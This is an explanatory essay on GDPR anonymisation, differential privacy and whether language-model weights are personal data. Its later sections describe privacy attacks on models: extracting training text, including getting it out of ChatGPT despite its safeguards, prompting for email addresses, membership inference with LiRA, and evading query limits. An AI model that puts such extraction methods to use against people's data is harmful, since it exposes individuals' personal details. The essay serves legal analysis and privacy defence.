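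Suppose the applicant once failed to repay a loan and is one of 200 borrowers in the bank's data with the same attributes, 60 of whom failed to repay. The default rate is 30.0% with her record and 29.6% (59 of 199) without it, so the bank would draw the same conclusion either way. If she were the only borrower with those attributes, the statistic would be about her, because the rate would be 100% with her record and could not be calculated without it.

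Abowd and colleagues defend the census experiment with the same comparison, which they call leave-one-out reasoning. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as white, so a reader can guess that a particular resident is white with equal confidence whether or not she answered the census. But if someone is unique in her block and differs from her neighbours, removing her answers removes her combination of characteristics from the tables, and a reader can no longer infer it. The match rate for the whole country was a poor measure of privacy because it mixed these two kinds of inference.

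The comparison can take a lot of work. For the census, it would have meant repeating the swapping, counting and reconstruction for each person, so the team used the two kinds of guessing instead. The EDPB's draft also gives no number for how different the two results must be. A footnote requires only a "significantly different" belief about the person, on which someone could act.

### Differential privacy

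Differential privacy puts a number on this difference. It is a property of the process that produces an output, which has to involve some randomness. A process *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

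The definition also limits what a reader can learn about whether someone was in the data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Alex was in the study, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 0.111 × 2.718 = 0.302, which is a probability of 0.302/1.302, or about 23%. Other values of ε give very different limits:

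| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

These are worst cases, and most outputs reveal less. The limit applies only to what Alex's own data adds. If Alex smokes, a study showing that smoking causes cancer can still change what a reader thinks about Alex's health. As in the loan example, this would happen whether or not Alex took part.

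For a count, an organisation can meet the definition by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, with an average error of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the clinic's 204 older patients with diabetes might become 203 or 206, which hardly matters to a researcher. The single younger patient might become 0 or 3, so nobody can be sure whether that patient exists. Protection weakens with each additional output about the same people. Ten tables with ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of up to 5. Tracking the combined ε addresses the problem that totals which look harmless separately can be harmful together.

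*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the EDPB's comparison. It describes differential privacy as limiting how much any inference can differ between outputs made with and without a person's data, and a membership inference attack as testing whether someone can tell those outputs apart. The mathematical limit holds against any attacker, whatever else they know, whereas a failed attack shows only that one particular attack could not tell the outputs apart.

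They also warn that the strength of the guarantee depends on whether it covers a single record or all of a person's data. The EDPB's comparison removes all of the person's data. If a clinic applies ε = 1 to each row of its table and a patient has ten rows, the limit for that patient is only ε = 10, which the table above shows is a weak guarantee.

### Noise and its opponents

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack with the commercial files. The attack was correct for 21.7% of the unique people who differed from their neighbours, almost the same as guessing in proportion to the block's makeup. When half of all households were swapped instead, the attack was still correct for 76.4% of these people.

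The protection makes the data less accurate for the smallest places. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 74% of the records behind the 2010 tables matched a real census response on sex, age band, race and ethnicity, compared with 8% under the new system. Ruggles and Van Riper had warned that errors in local figures would make the census less useful for social and health research.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned adding noise to any new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes coarsening the preferred method and allows the agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, says this limits them to techniques from the early 1970s. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026),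 the change can reduce the amount and detail of data about small areas and groups. The Census Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

Coarsening can work if an agency publishes far fewer overlapping tables. But as the county with two breweries shows, the agency must check whether someone could combine each set of tables to work out the data behind them. Coarsening also sets no general limit, like ε, on how much the tables reveal.

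### Singling out, and the missing value of ε

European regulators were once sceptical of differential privacy too. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party concluded that k-anonymity, which requires at least *k* records to share each combination of details, would prevent someone from singling out a person, but that differential privacy might not. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) defined singling out mathematically and reached the opposite conclusion.

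In their definition, an attacker looks at the output and writes a description that should match exactly one record in the original dataset. A description can often do this by luck. In a dataset of 365 people, "born on 15 March" matches exactly one person about 37% of the time. The attack therefore counts only if the description is so narrow that, if written without seeing the output, it would almost certainly match nobody.

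A k-anonymous table can supply such a description. Suppose it shows that five patients share a long list of unusual details, and gives only their year of birth. The list would match hardly anyone by chance, but the table shows that it matches five people. The attacker adds "born between 1 January and 14 March", which is true of about one person in five. The chance that exactly one of the five fits is

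5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A differentially private output depends too little on any one person to help in this way, provided that ε is small.

This result removes the basis for treating k-anonymity as a guarantee against singling out, but it doesn't make every k-anonymous table personal data. The attacker has isolated a record without knowing whose it is, or even whether the attempt succeeded, and under the EDPB's draft an isolated record is a reason for further analysis. Cohen and Nissim also caution that a process that resists their attack may still allow someone to single out a person by other means.

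An organisation that uses differential privacy has to choose a value for ε, and the GDPR doesn't specify an acceptable one. Deriving one from the legal test would be hard, because ε limits how much a belief can change, while the test depends on how likely identification is in the end. With ε = 1, a stranger who starts out 1% confident can become at most 2.7% confident, but a colleague who starts out 50% confident can reach 73%. The same output might therefore be safe to give to the stranger but not to the colleague. A company that calls its statistics "differentially private" without giving ε, and without saying whether the guarantee covers a whole person or a single row, has provided almost no information about whether they are anonymous.

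## Whether a trained model is itself personal data

The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines treat an AI model as aggregate data because it represents correlations in the original information, not the information itself. This is right for a simple model such as a linear regression. Brännvall and colleagues point out that its few coefficients come from summary statistics of the training data, so they are statistics too. But a large language model has billions of weights, enough to retain details of individual records. A model can therefore range from a set of averages to a near-copy of its training data.

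A model's outputs and its weights raise separate questions about personal data. If a chatbot outputs a named person's address, that output is personal data, and even the authorities most favourable to developers accept this. The dispute is about the weights. Their status determines whether the GDPR applies when a developer stores a model, sells it or posts it online, even if nobody is querying it.

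### Hamburg's argument from tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, makes the fullest case that a language model's weights are never personal data. It starts by explaining that software cuts text into tokens, fragments usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word, and turns each into a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model learns how likely each token is to follow others in a given context. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" is more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The model doesn't store the full name anywhere.

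The commissioner then compares these fragments with the data in the CJEU's cases. A vehicle identification number identifies a particular car and, through it, the owner, and an exam script is used to assess one candidate. A token has no such function. If "ller" tends to follow "Mü", that is a fact about German rather than about Mia Müller. On this view the weights do not relate to anyone, so it makes no difference how easily someone could identify a person.

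The commissioner accepts that researchers have made some models reproduce training data, including information about people, but doubts that this makes the models personal data. A matching output could be a coincidence, and to rule that out an attacker would need the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. One research team estimated the cost of an attack at $200, but in the commissioner's view this covered only the 25 million queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany, in which case extraction would not be a means reasonably likely to be used.

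The argument from tokens would also mean that an ordinary letter about Mia Müller is not personal data once it is stored on a computer. The computer stores the letter as a series of numbers for single characters, and none of those numbers relates to her either, but the information that someone can recover from them does. The commissioner rejects a comparison with encrypted files because no key restores the training data completely. That is true, but one recovered phone number is personal data even if everything else is lost.

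The argument from effort has a different flaw, which is that getting personal data out of a model doesn't always require an attack or access to the training data. Researchers must compare a model's outputs with its training data to measure how much it has memorised, but someone who wants Müller's phone number can check it by ringing the number the model gives. Anyone can learn a film star's birthday by asking a chatbot.

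### The EDPB's case-by-case test

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB for an opinion, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB (2024) replied that December in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must assess each model separately.

A model designed to supply information about people in its training data cannot be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice. Other models may have personal data "absorbed" in their parameters in mathematical form. The EDPB doesn't accept that this form breaks the data's link to a person.

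Such a model is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely, using reasonable means, for any person whose data went into the training:

- that someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. A model that anyone can download or use may need to withstand more testing than one that only employees can reach, because nobody knows who will attack it or how. A developer must also document its claim that a model is anonymous. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the authority has not extracted anyone's data from the model.

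Other European authorities have mostly moved in the same direction. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* (Francis, Do and Gray) reports that Denmark's authority took the same side as Hamburg's in 2023, regarding a successful attack on a model as a data breach but not as a reason to call the model personal data. Baden-Württemberg's authority disagreed with Hamburg's in October 2024. It thinks a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that models can reproduce personal information verbatim, and opened a consultation on what to do about it. France's authority, the CNIL (2025), noted that the GDPR often applies to models because they memorise. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to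 the GDPR* (2026) gives developers a method for determining whether the GDPR applies to their models.

### Models as pseudonymised data

Six years before the EDPB's opinion, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) compared some models to pseudonymised records in *Algorithms that remember*, and argued that these models should count as personal data. Suppose a company has a model trained on one dataset, and a second dataset about some of the same people. In a model inversion attack, the company uses the model and the second dataset together to recover some of the training data about those people. The model is then like a set of pseudonymised records, with the second dataset as the key.

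Veale and colleagues give the example of a model that recommended doses of a common anticoagulant. Researchers who had demographic information about the patients in the training data could use the model to estimate those patients' genetic markers, a technique called model inversion. Critics replied that this did not breach privacy. Part of the estimate would work for any similar patient, but Veale and colleagues note that inversion is more accurate for people in the training data than for others. Under the EDPB's later comparison of outputs with and without a person's records, only that extra accuracy relies on the patient's own data.

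A support vector machine, an older type of model, contains some of its training records, so no attack is needed to extract them. This disproves the idea that training always turns records into abstract patterns, though Hamburg made its claim only about language models.

In 2018 Veale and colleagues could assume that pseudonymised data was personal data. Since *EDPS v SRB*, their analogy with such data supports a narrower conclusion, that a model open to inversion is personal data for a holder who has the second dataset or could reasonably get it. Veale and colleagues were also cautious about the whole approach, because they knew of no such attacks outside research and thought it arbitrary for people's rights over a model to depend on whether it has a security flaw. Someone whom a model profiles unfairly may have no rights over it because it lacks that flaw.

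### California's "abstract digital formats"

California addressed the question in Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The bill took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. It lists formats in which personal information can exist, from paper and vinyl records to "abstract digital formats". These include compressed and encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

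California's privacy agency thought the bill only underscored existing law, as Mahoney (2024) told its board in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*. The technology industry association CCIA (2024) wanted the governor to veto the bill and called its inclusion of AI systems inaccurate and misleading.

The law's final text refers to "systems" and doesn't define them, although Francis and colleagues report that an earlier draft had named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". A system can include the interface and filters around a model. A legislative analysis from August 2024 suggests that a company could meet a deletion request in any of several ways, including filtering the system's inputs and outputs. On that reading, the weights could stay unchanged, so the law may regulate a chatbot's output about Californians more than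 the contents of its weights.

### Two copyright rulings

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains a copy of a protected work, and two rulings in November 2025 answered it differently. The High Court in London found that the weights of Stability AI's image generator did not store Getty Images' photographs and were not an infringing copy of them. A week later the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics of well-known German songs, and the court held that the models contained copies of them, even if only as probability values. Both are first-instance rulings, and the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

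The CJEU may not settle the matter soon. *Like Company v Google* is a Hungarian case about news articles in the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini. The non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Like Company's articles had been used to train Gemini. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, Szpunar also suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright.

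The Munich court's reasoning fits the EDPB's opinion well, because both bodies infer what the weights contain from what someone can extract from them. But neither copyright ruling decides the data protection question, since copyright protects the way an author expresses something, whereas personal data can be a bare fact. A model can reveal a patient's diagnosis in a paraphrase without copying any text, and reciting an old song may reveal nothing about a living person.

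### A head of government, a caretaker and an invented crime

The EDPB's draft guidelines treat a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If the same rule applies to models, as the 2024 opinion's reference to "any data subject" implies, a model that has memorised even one person's data is not anonymous. How hard the rule is to satisfy depends on what counts as information about a person.

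The date of birth of a head of government appears on thousands of web pages, so deleting one news article from the training data would not change a model's answer. But the EDPB's comparison removes all of the person's data, and a model trained without any page about her could not give the date. The original model's answer therefore relies on data about her. The EDPB's exclusion of inferences from general knowledge gives a developer only a weak objection, because the draft explains the exclusion by reference to generalisations, such as the popularity of green, and nobody can work out a politician's birthday by generalising from other people. A better objection is that the inference must be liable to affect her rights and interests, which such a well-known birthday hardly does. This would not help with an illness or a criminal conviction. If a famous person's data counts, practically no general-purpose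 chatbot model is anonymous under the GDPR, because a useful one has to provide a good deal of information about public figures. Developers may fare better in the United States, where, as Francis and colleagues note, privacy laws exempt much publicly available information.

Suppose that a school caretaker's date of birth appears once, in a club newsletter. If the model reliably gives that date when someone types her name, it fails the test, even if it has memorised nothing about anyone else. But suppose instead that the model gives a day and month of birth for each of 10,000 private people and has memorised only hers. About 27 of the other answers would be right by luck (10,000/365), and a user could not tell which answers to trust. By the EDPB's standard, that user has not learned the caretaker's birthday. The result changes if the model gives her date every time while its guesses about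 other people vary, because the user can then identify the memorised answer by repeating the question.

The difference between a model's answers and its weights is clearest when the answers are false. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian authority about incorrect information that ChatGPT had given about an individual. According to *Generative AI and data protection*, OpenAI had not corrected it. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. ChatGPT had invented the crime, but its answer also included the man's real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

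The answer about the murders is personal data even though it is false, but it is less clear whether the weights contain it. The EDPB's opinion covers inaccurate personal data that a model infers statistically, which suggests that they do. The comparison in the 2026 draft suggests that they don't, because a model trained without any of the man's data might still invent a crime for someone with his name. The correct details in the answer are stronger evidence that the weights relate to him, because a model trained without his data would probably not produce them, unless they were lucky guesses in the first place.

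He therefore also gains little from a right to correct the weights, which may contain no false entry. He needs the chatbot to stop giving the false answer. Even Hamburg's commissioner says people can ask the company operating a chatbot to rectify or erase what it says about them.

### Holding the weights or only sending queries

The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, so a model may be personal data for the company that has the weights but not for a customer who can only query it. The company can ask unlimited questions, inspect the weights and switch off any filter, while the customer gets a limited number of filtered answers, perhaps only labels such as "high risk". Brännvall and colleagues point out that the EDPB's draft doesn't specify whether to assess the weights or the answers.

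The customer's use can therefore fall outside the GDPR even if the weights are personal data for the company. The CNIL seems to accept this. MLex's *AI model providers get French privacy watchdog's views on GDPR applicability* (2025) quotes the CNIL's suggestion that robust filters in the surrounding system can ensure that using a model does not involve processing personal data. This depends on the filters working, and Brännvall and colleagues note that attacks can succeed even when a model returns only labels, and that an attacker can avoid a query limit by spreading queries over many accounts.

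Strictly speaking, it is odd to call the weights anonymous "for" this customer, who never has them and processes only questions and answers. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, argues that whether the model itself contains personal data depends on the perspective of the people who write the prompts and those who can see the outputs. This view works well for a company that uses a model to sort invoices and has no reason to ask about anyone. It is less convincing as a defence for the developer, who can also write prompts, and without the filters.

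In the reverse case, where the user can identify someone and the developer cannot, the developer has less room to argue that the model is not personal data. Suppose a patient's sister knows the opening lines of a hospital letter. She types them in, and the model continues with the diagnosis. The developer did not know the letter was in the training data. The model can still be personal data for the developer because a user can identify the patient, just as vehicle numbers could be personal data for Scania because repairers might be able to link them to people. A developer that opens its model to the public therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance. If it publishes the weights, every recipient can examine them without limit, and the output filters no longer protect anyone.

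### What changes if the weights are personal data

A developer may say that nobody has extracted anything from its model. That does not settle the question, because it is enough that someone reasonably could. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, argue that memorising personal data is itself processing that needs a legal justification, and that the harm becomes more serious as the information becomes easier to reach. The practical consequences for the developer are considerable:

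| Event | If the weights are personal data | If only prompts and answers are |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for access | The request also covers the model | The request covers prompts and answers |
| Someone asks for erasure | A filter may not be enough | A filter may be enough |
| The developer sells the model | It needs a legal ground for the transfer | The GDPR does not apply to the sale |
| A thief copies the weights | This is a personal data breach | It is a loss of trade secrets |

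Some of these rights fit a model badly. Veale and colleagues doubt that anyone could demand a copy of a whole model, since it might reveal other people's data. They think rules on where data comes from would be more useful. A buyer that cannot contact everyone in the training data might have to publish that it received the model and from whom. This would let outsiders trace the trade in models, which is otherwise hard to see. The right to object fits even less well, since a query draws on the whole model and one person's objection could in theory stop everyone from using it.

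Erasure is the hardest duty to perform. A developer can retrain the model without the person's data, which is expensive, or try to change the existing weights so that the model no longer reproduces the data, which is called unlearning. Brännvall and colleagues warn that approximate unlearning is hard to verify, and that removing some people's records can leave others more exposed. Filters are cheaper, but Francis and colleagues observe that the company has to keep the person's details to recognise and block them.

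### Models trained unlawfully

Hamburg's commissioner says that training a model on personal data without a legal ground does not affect whether anyone may use the finished model. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous, because the GDPR then doesn't apply to running it. The company running the model must still comply with the GDPR for any personal data that users type in.

If the model retains personal data, the developer's later use needs its own legal ground. Many developers rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, and the EDPB wants them to include unlawful training in that assessment. A different company that deploys the model has to make its own appropriate assessment. It should consider, for instance, whether the data came from a data breach and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement.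 National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, bars the use of data processed in violation of the rules.

This gives a developer that broke the law in training a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous, but the EDPB stresses that asserting this is not enough. Even if the claim is sound, authorities can still fine the developer for the training itself or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. Where erasing part of the dataset is impossible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate, and they may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. But an order to delete a published model covers only the copies that the developer controls. The developer may have to notify the companies that received the model, and a developer that posted the weights in a public repository often doesn't know who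 they are.

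## Testing a model for information about individuals

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to get any person's data out of it. Developers and researchers cannot check this by inspecting the model's weights, because nobody can tell which facts those billions of numbers encode, so they attack the model instead. In an extraction test, they try to make the model reproduce text from its training data, and in a membership inference test, they try to work out whether a particular text was in that data.

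### Why models memorise

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Most text becomes easier to predict as the model learns grammar and common facts. But no general pattern determines the next digit of a phone number, so the model can predict the number reliably only by retaining it.

KC and colleagues list four factors that earlier experiments linked to more memorisation or easier extraction: rare or unique sequences, duplicated examples, larger models and longer prompts. A sequence can be both rare and duplicated if it is unlike any other text but appears many times. The details most at risk are therefore probably those that belong to one person and appear on several pages, such as a mobile number in the footer of every page of a plumber's website.

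### How an extraction test works

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test. The tester takes a 100-token passage of known training text, gives the model the first 50 tokens and lets it continue. The extraction succeeds if the model outputs the other 50 exactly, and the result is the share of passages extracted.

The first attacks were less systematic. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text in bulk with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out passages that looked memorised. They found hundreds of verbatim passages from the training data, some with names and contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to get training text out of ChatGPT despite its safeguards. These attacks proved that training text can be extracted, but a success rate means little unless the tester knows how often a model would predict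 the same text without having memorised it.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training ended, which it cannot have memorised. When the model had to continue a passage by only ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

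A model can be tested for personal details even though they are usually short, because a ten-digit phone number is much harder to guess than ten tokens of an encyclopaedia article. The right comparison is with phone numbers that the model has never seen.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether models from the Pythia family would reproduce 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training dataset. They gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model's rate was almost 20% for email addresses but about 3% for phone numbers without a country code.

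An attacker may not need the preceding text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-J-6B, another model trained on the Pile, was prompted with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject were blank. In 5,000 attempts, the model produced on average 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails it was trained on. Checking the addresses against the training data was essential, because a model asked for an email address will almost always write something that looks like one.

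Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such studies greatly overstate the risk. They tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most of these successes occurred because the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as the person's name or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When they excluded prompts that overlapped strongly with the answer, the success rate fell to almost zero. With strong hints, the models could also produce addresses that were not in their training data.

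This objection weakens the 20% figure for email addresses, because Subramani and colleagues did not exclude prompts with such hints. It also fits the EDPB's rule on inferences. If a model guesses jane.smith@gmail.com from the name Jane Smith, the guess is based on how people choose addresses, not on anything recorded about her. However, the objection does not explain the Enron result, because a blank header contains no names.

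Luo and colleagues also ran a test without hints, asking the models for lists of addresses or phone numbers. Their largest model produced 2,074 real phone numbers, but these made up only about 0.3% of the numbers in its output. As with the 10,000 guessed birthdays, a user who cannot tell the real answers from the invented ones has not learned anything about anyone. That would change if the real numbers came up more consistently than the invented ones, or if the user could easily check which were real.

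None of these models is close to the chatbots most people use in December 2026. Researchers need the training data to check what a model has memorised, and most developers keep theirs secret. Larger models tend to memorise more, but training methods have also changed. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) reports tests in which newer generations of Gemma models memorised less than older ones. Estimating a current chatbot's memorisation rate from either trend alone would be unwise.

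### Memorised text that nobody could extract

The standard test counts only the model's most likely continuation. A model can also produce less likely ones if someone asks often enough, so Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability of each continuation. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author to see how probable unseen text could be. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book. But only 12.3% of the book was text that someone would have a 95% chance of obtaining word for word within 100,000 attempts.

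Some of the remaining text had a probability of about 10⁻²¹. Producing it with the same chance of success would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at 1,000 attempts a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorised and realistic to reproduce. This suits the GDPR, under which only methods reasonably likely to be used count.

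Someone who has the weights, however, can calculate the probability of a text directly instead of waiting for the model to output it. This might reveal a birthday, since the attacker can compare the probabilities of all 366 possible dates, but it does not help recover an unknown page of a novel. A developer that publishes its weights therefore cannot show that a short personal detail is safe from extraction solely by counting the attempts needed to make the model output it.

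### How a membership inference test works

In a membership inference test, an attacker who already has a text measures the model's loss on it, meaning how badly the model predicts it. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data, but the text may just be easy to predict.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a similar dataset, so that about half of them are trained on any given text. The attacker then scores each text by whether the target model's loss on it is more typical of the reference models trained on that text or of the others. The attack flags every text that scores above a chosen threshold.

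The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a text raises both rates. The AUC, a single summary figure, is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

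Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on language models at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. When they matched the amount of training data to each model's size and went through it once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. The 85-million-parameter model had the highest AUC, 0.699, and the billion-parameter model had 0.553, so the AUC did not rise steadily with size. The attack could do better on models trained on less data. A 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.753 after a single pass through about a million texts. Repetition also raised the AUC, from 0.573 after one model's first pass through its data to 0.797 after its tenth.

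Luo and colleagues tried eight less compute-intensive attacks on texts containing email addresses. The AUC was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that even LiRA's effectiveness has been overstated, particularly for models whose developers took standard steps against overfitting. One reason, which also applies to the account-matching attacks, is that experiments usually draw half of the candidates from the training data, and flags are less reliable when real matches are rare. With a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, 98% of flags are right if half of the candidates were in the training data, but fewer than 5% are right if one in 1,000 was.

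The legal test is whether the means are reasonable, and almost nobody could reasonably train 128 copies of a large commercial model. The results of Hayes and colleagues are more useful as an upper limit on what similar attacks could achieve with less compute. The harm also depends on the training data, since being in a web crawl reveals far less about someone than being in a hospital's records.

A developer cannot use a membership inference test as a substitute for an extraction test, or vice versa, because a model may be unlikely to reproduce a text even when a test can show that the text was in its training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were in the training data. But Hayes and colleagues calculated that extracting even the easiest of these would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

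### Training with differential privacy

A developer can limit both risks in advance by training with differential privacy, which caps how much one person's data, or one record, can change the result. In ordinary training, software works out how to change the weights so that the model predicts a batch of examples better. The usual private method adds two steps:

1. Clipping: the software calculates the change that each example calls for and shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that an unusual example cannot have an outsized influence.
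2. Noise: it adds the clipped changes together, adds random noise in proportion to the fixed size, and only then updates the weights.

The noise hides whether any one example was in the batch. Large batches help because the useful changes add up while the noise stays the same size.

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025 with 1 billion parameters, was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Each training batch had about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy guarantee for each sequence is ε = 2, with a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ to allow for a tiny probability that this limit fails.

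These parameters cap the success of any membership inference attack on a sequence. An attack flags a sequence with a probability equal to its false positive rate (FPR) if the sequence was not in the training data, and its true positive rate (TPR) if it was. Differential privacy limits how far apart these probabilities can be:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate can be at most 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, so no attack will find more than about seven in every 1,000 training sequences. With ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which is not a useful limit because no rate can exceed 100%.

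A large ε does not prove that a model leaks. Brännvall and colleagues explain that the usual calculation assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, and that someone who has only the finished model may learn much less. But the developer then needs other evidence that the finished model reveals much less.

### What the protection costs

VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, answered 39.8% correctly. VaultGemma's developers said it was about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

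Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, examined what private models generate when they lack the relevant information. They trained GPT-J further on Wikipedia articles newer than its original data, prompted it to write articles on the same topics, and checked each claim automatically. For articles about AI products and related topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, compared with 33.8% after private training at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before the extra training, 32.9% were correct, so training at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain. The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. But human reviewers also found more unsupported claims with private training, and VaultGemma made more false statements than the non-private Gemma models.

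Training that stops a model from retaining a true fact about a private person may also make it more likely to invent a false claim about them. Once the chatbot outputs that claim, it is personal data too.

### A sequence, a document or a person

The GDPR protects people, but VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only a single training sequence. A long document may span several sequences, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. For seven copies of the same page, the combined ε could reach 14, which is practically no guarantee. The formal guarantee is even weaker for someone whose name and address appear on 50 different pages.

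Protecting all of a person's data requires grouping it by person first. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the example of a customer who repeats a bank account number in many emails. If the privacy guarantee covers only single emails, a model may still memorise the number. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes how to prevent this with the Enron emails. The software averages the model changes computed from one user's emails and limits the size of that average, so someone who wrote thousands of emails has no more influence than someone who wrote ten.

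But a "user" in this sense is normally the sender. If five colleagues write about Maria's illness, the guarantee protects each colleague's contribution, and Maria's diagnosis counts as part of five people's data. To cover her, the developer would have to find every text that relates to her, including those that don't name her. A hospital with one file per patient could do this, but it is hardly feasible for text from the open web.

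A developer can also limit differential privacy to the stage where it adapts an existing model to new data. The guarantee then covers only the new data, and anything the model memorised earlier stays in the weights. VaultGemma's developers warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

### What filters and removal prove about the weights

An output filter checks a chatbot's answers and blocks those that contain, say, a phone number or a long match with the training data, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If an extraction test fails because a filter blocked the answers, the result is evidence only about the service, not the model file. The filter's log may even prove that the model contains personal data, if it shows that the model repeatedly generated a real person's number.

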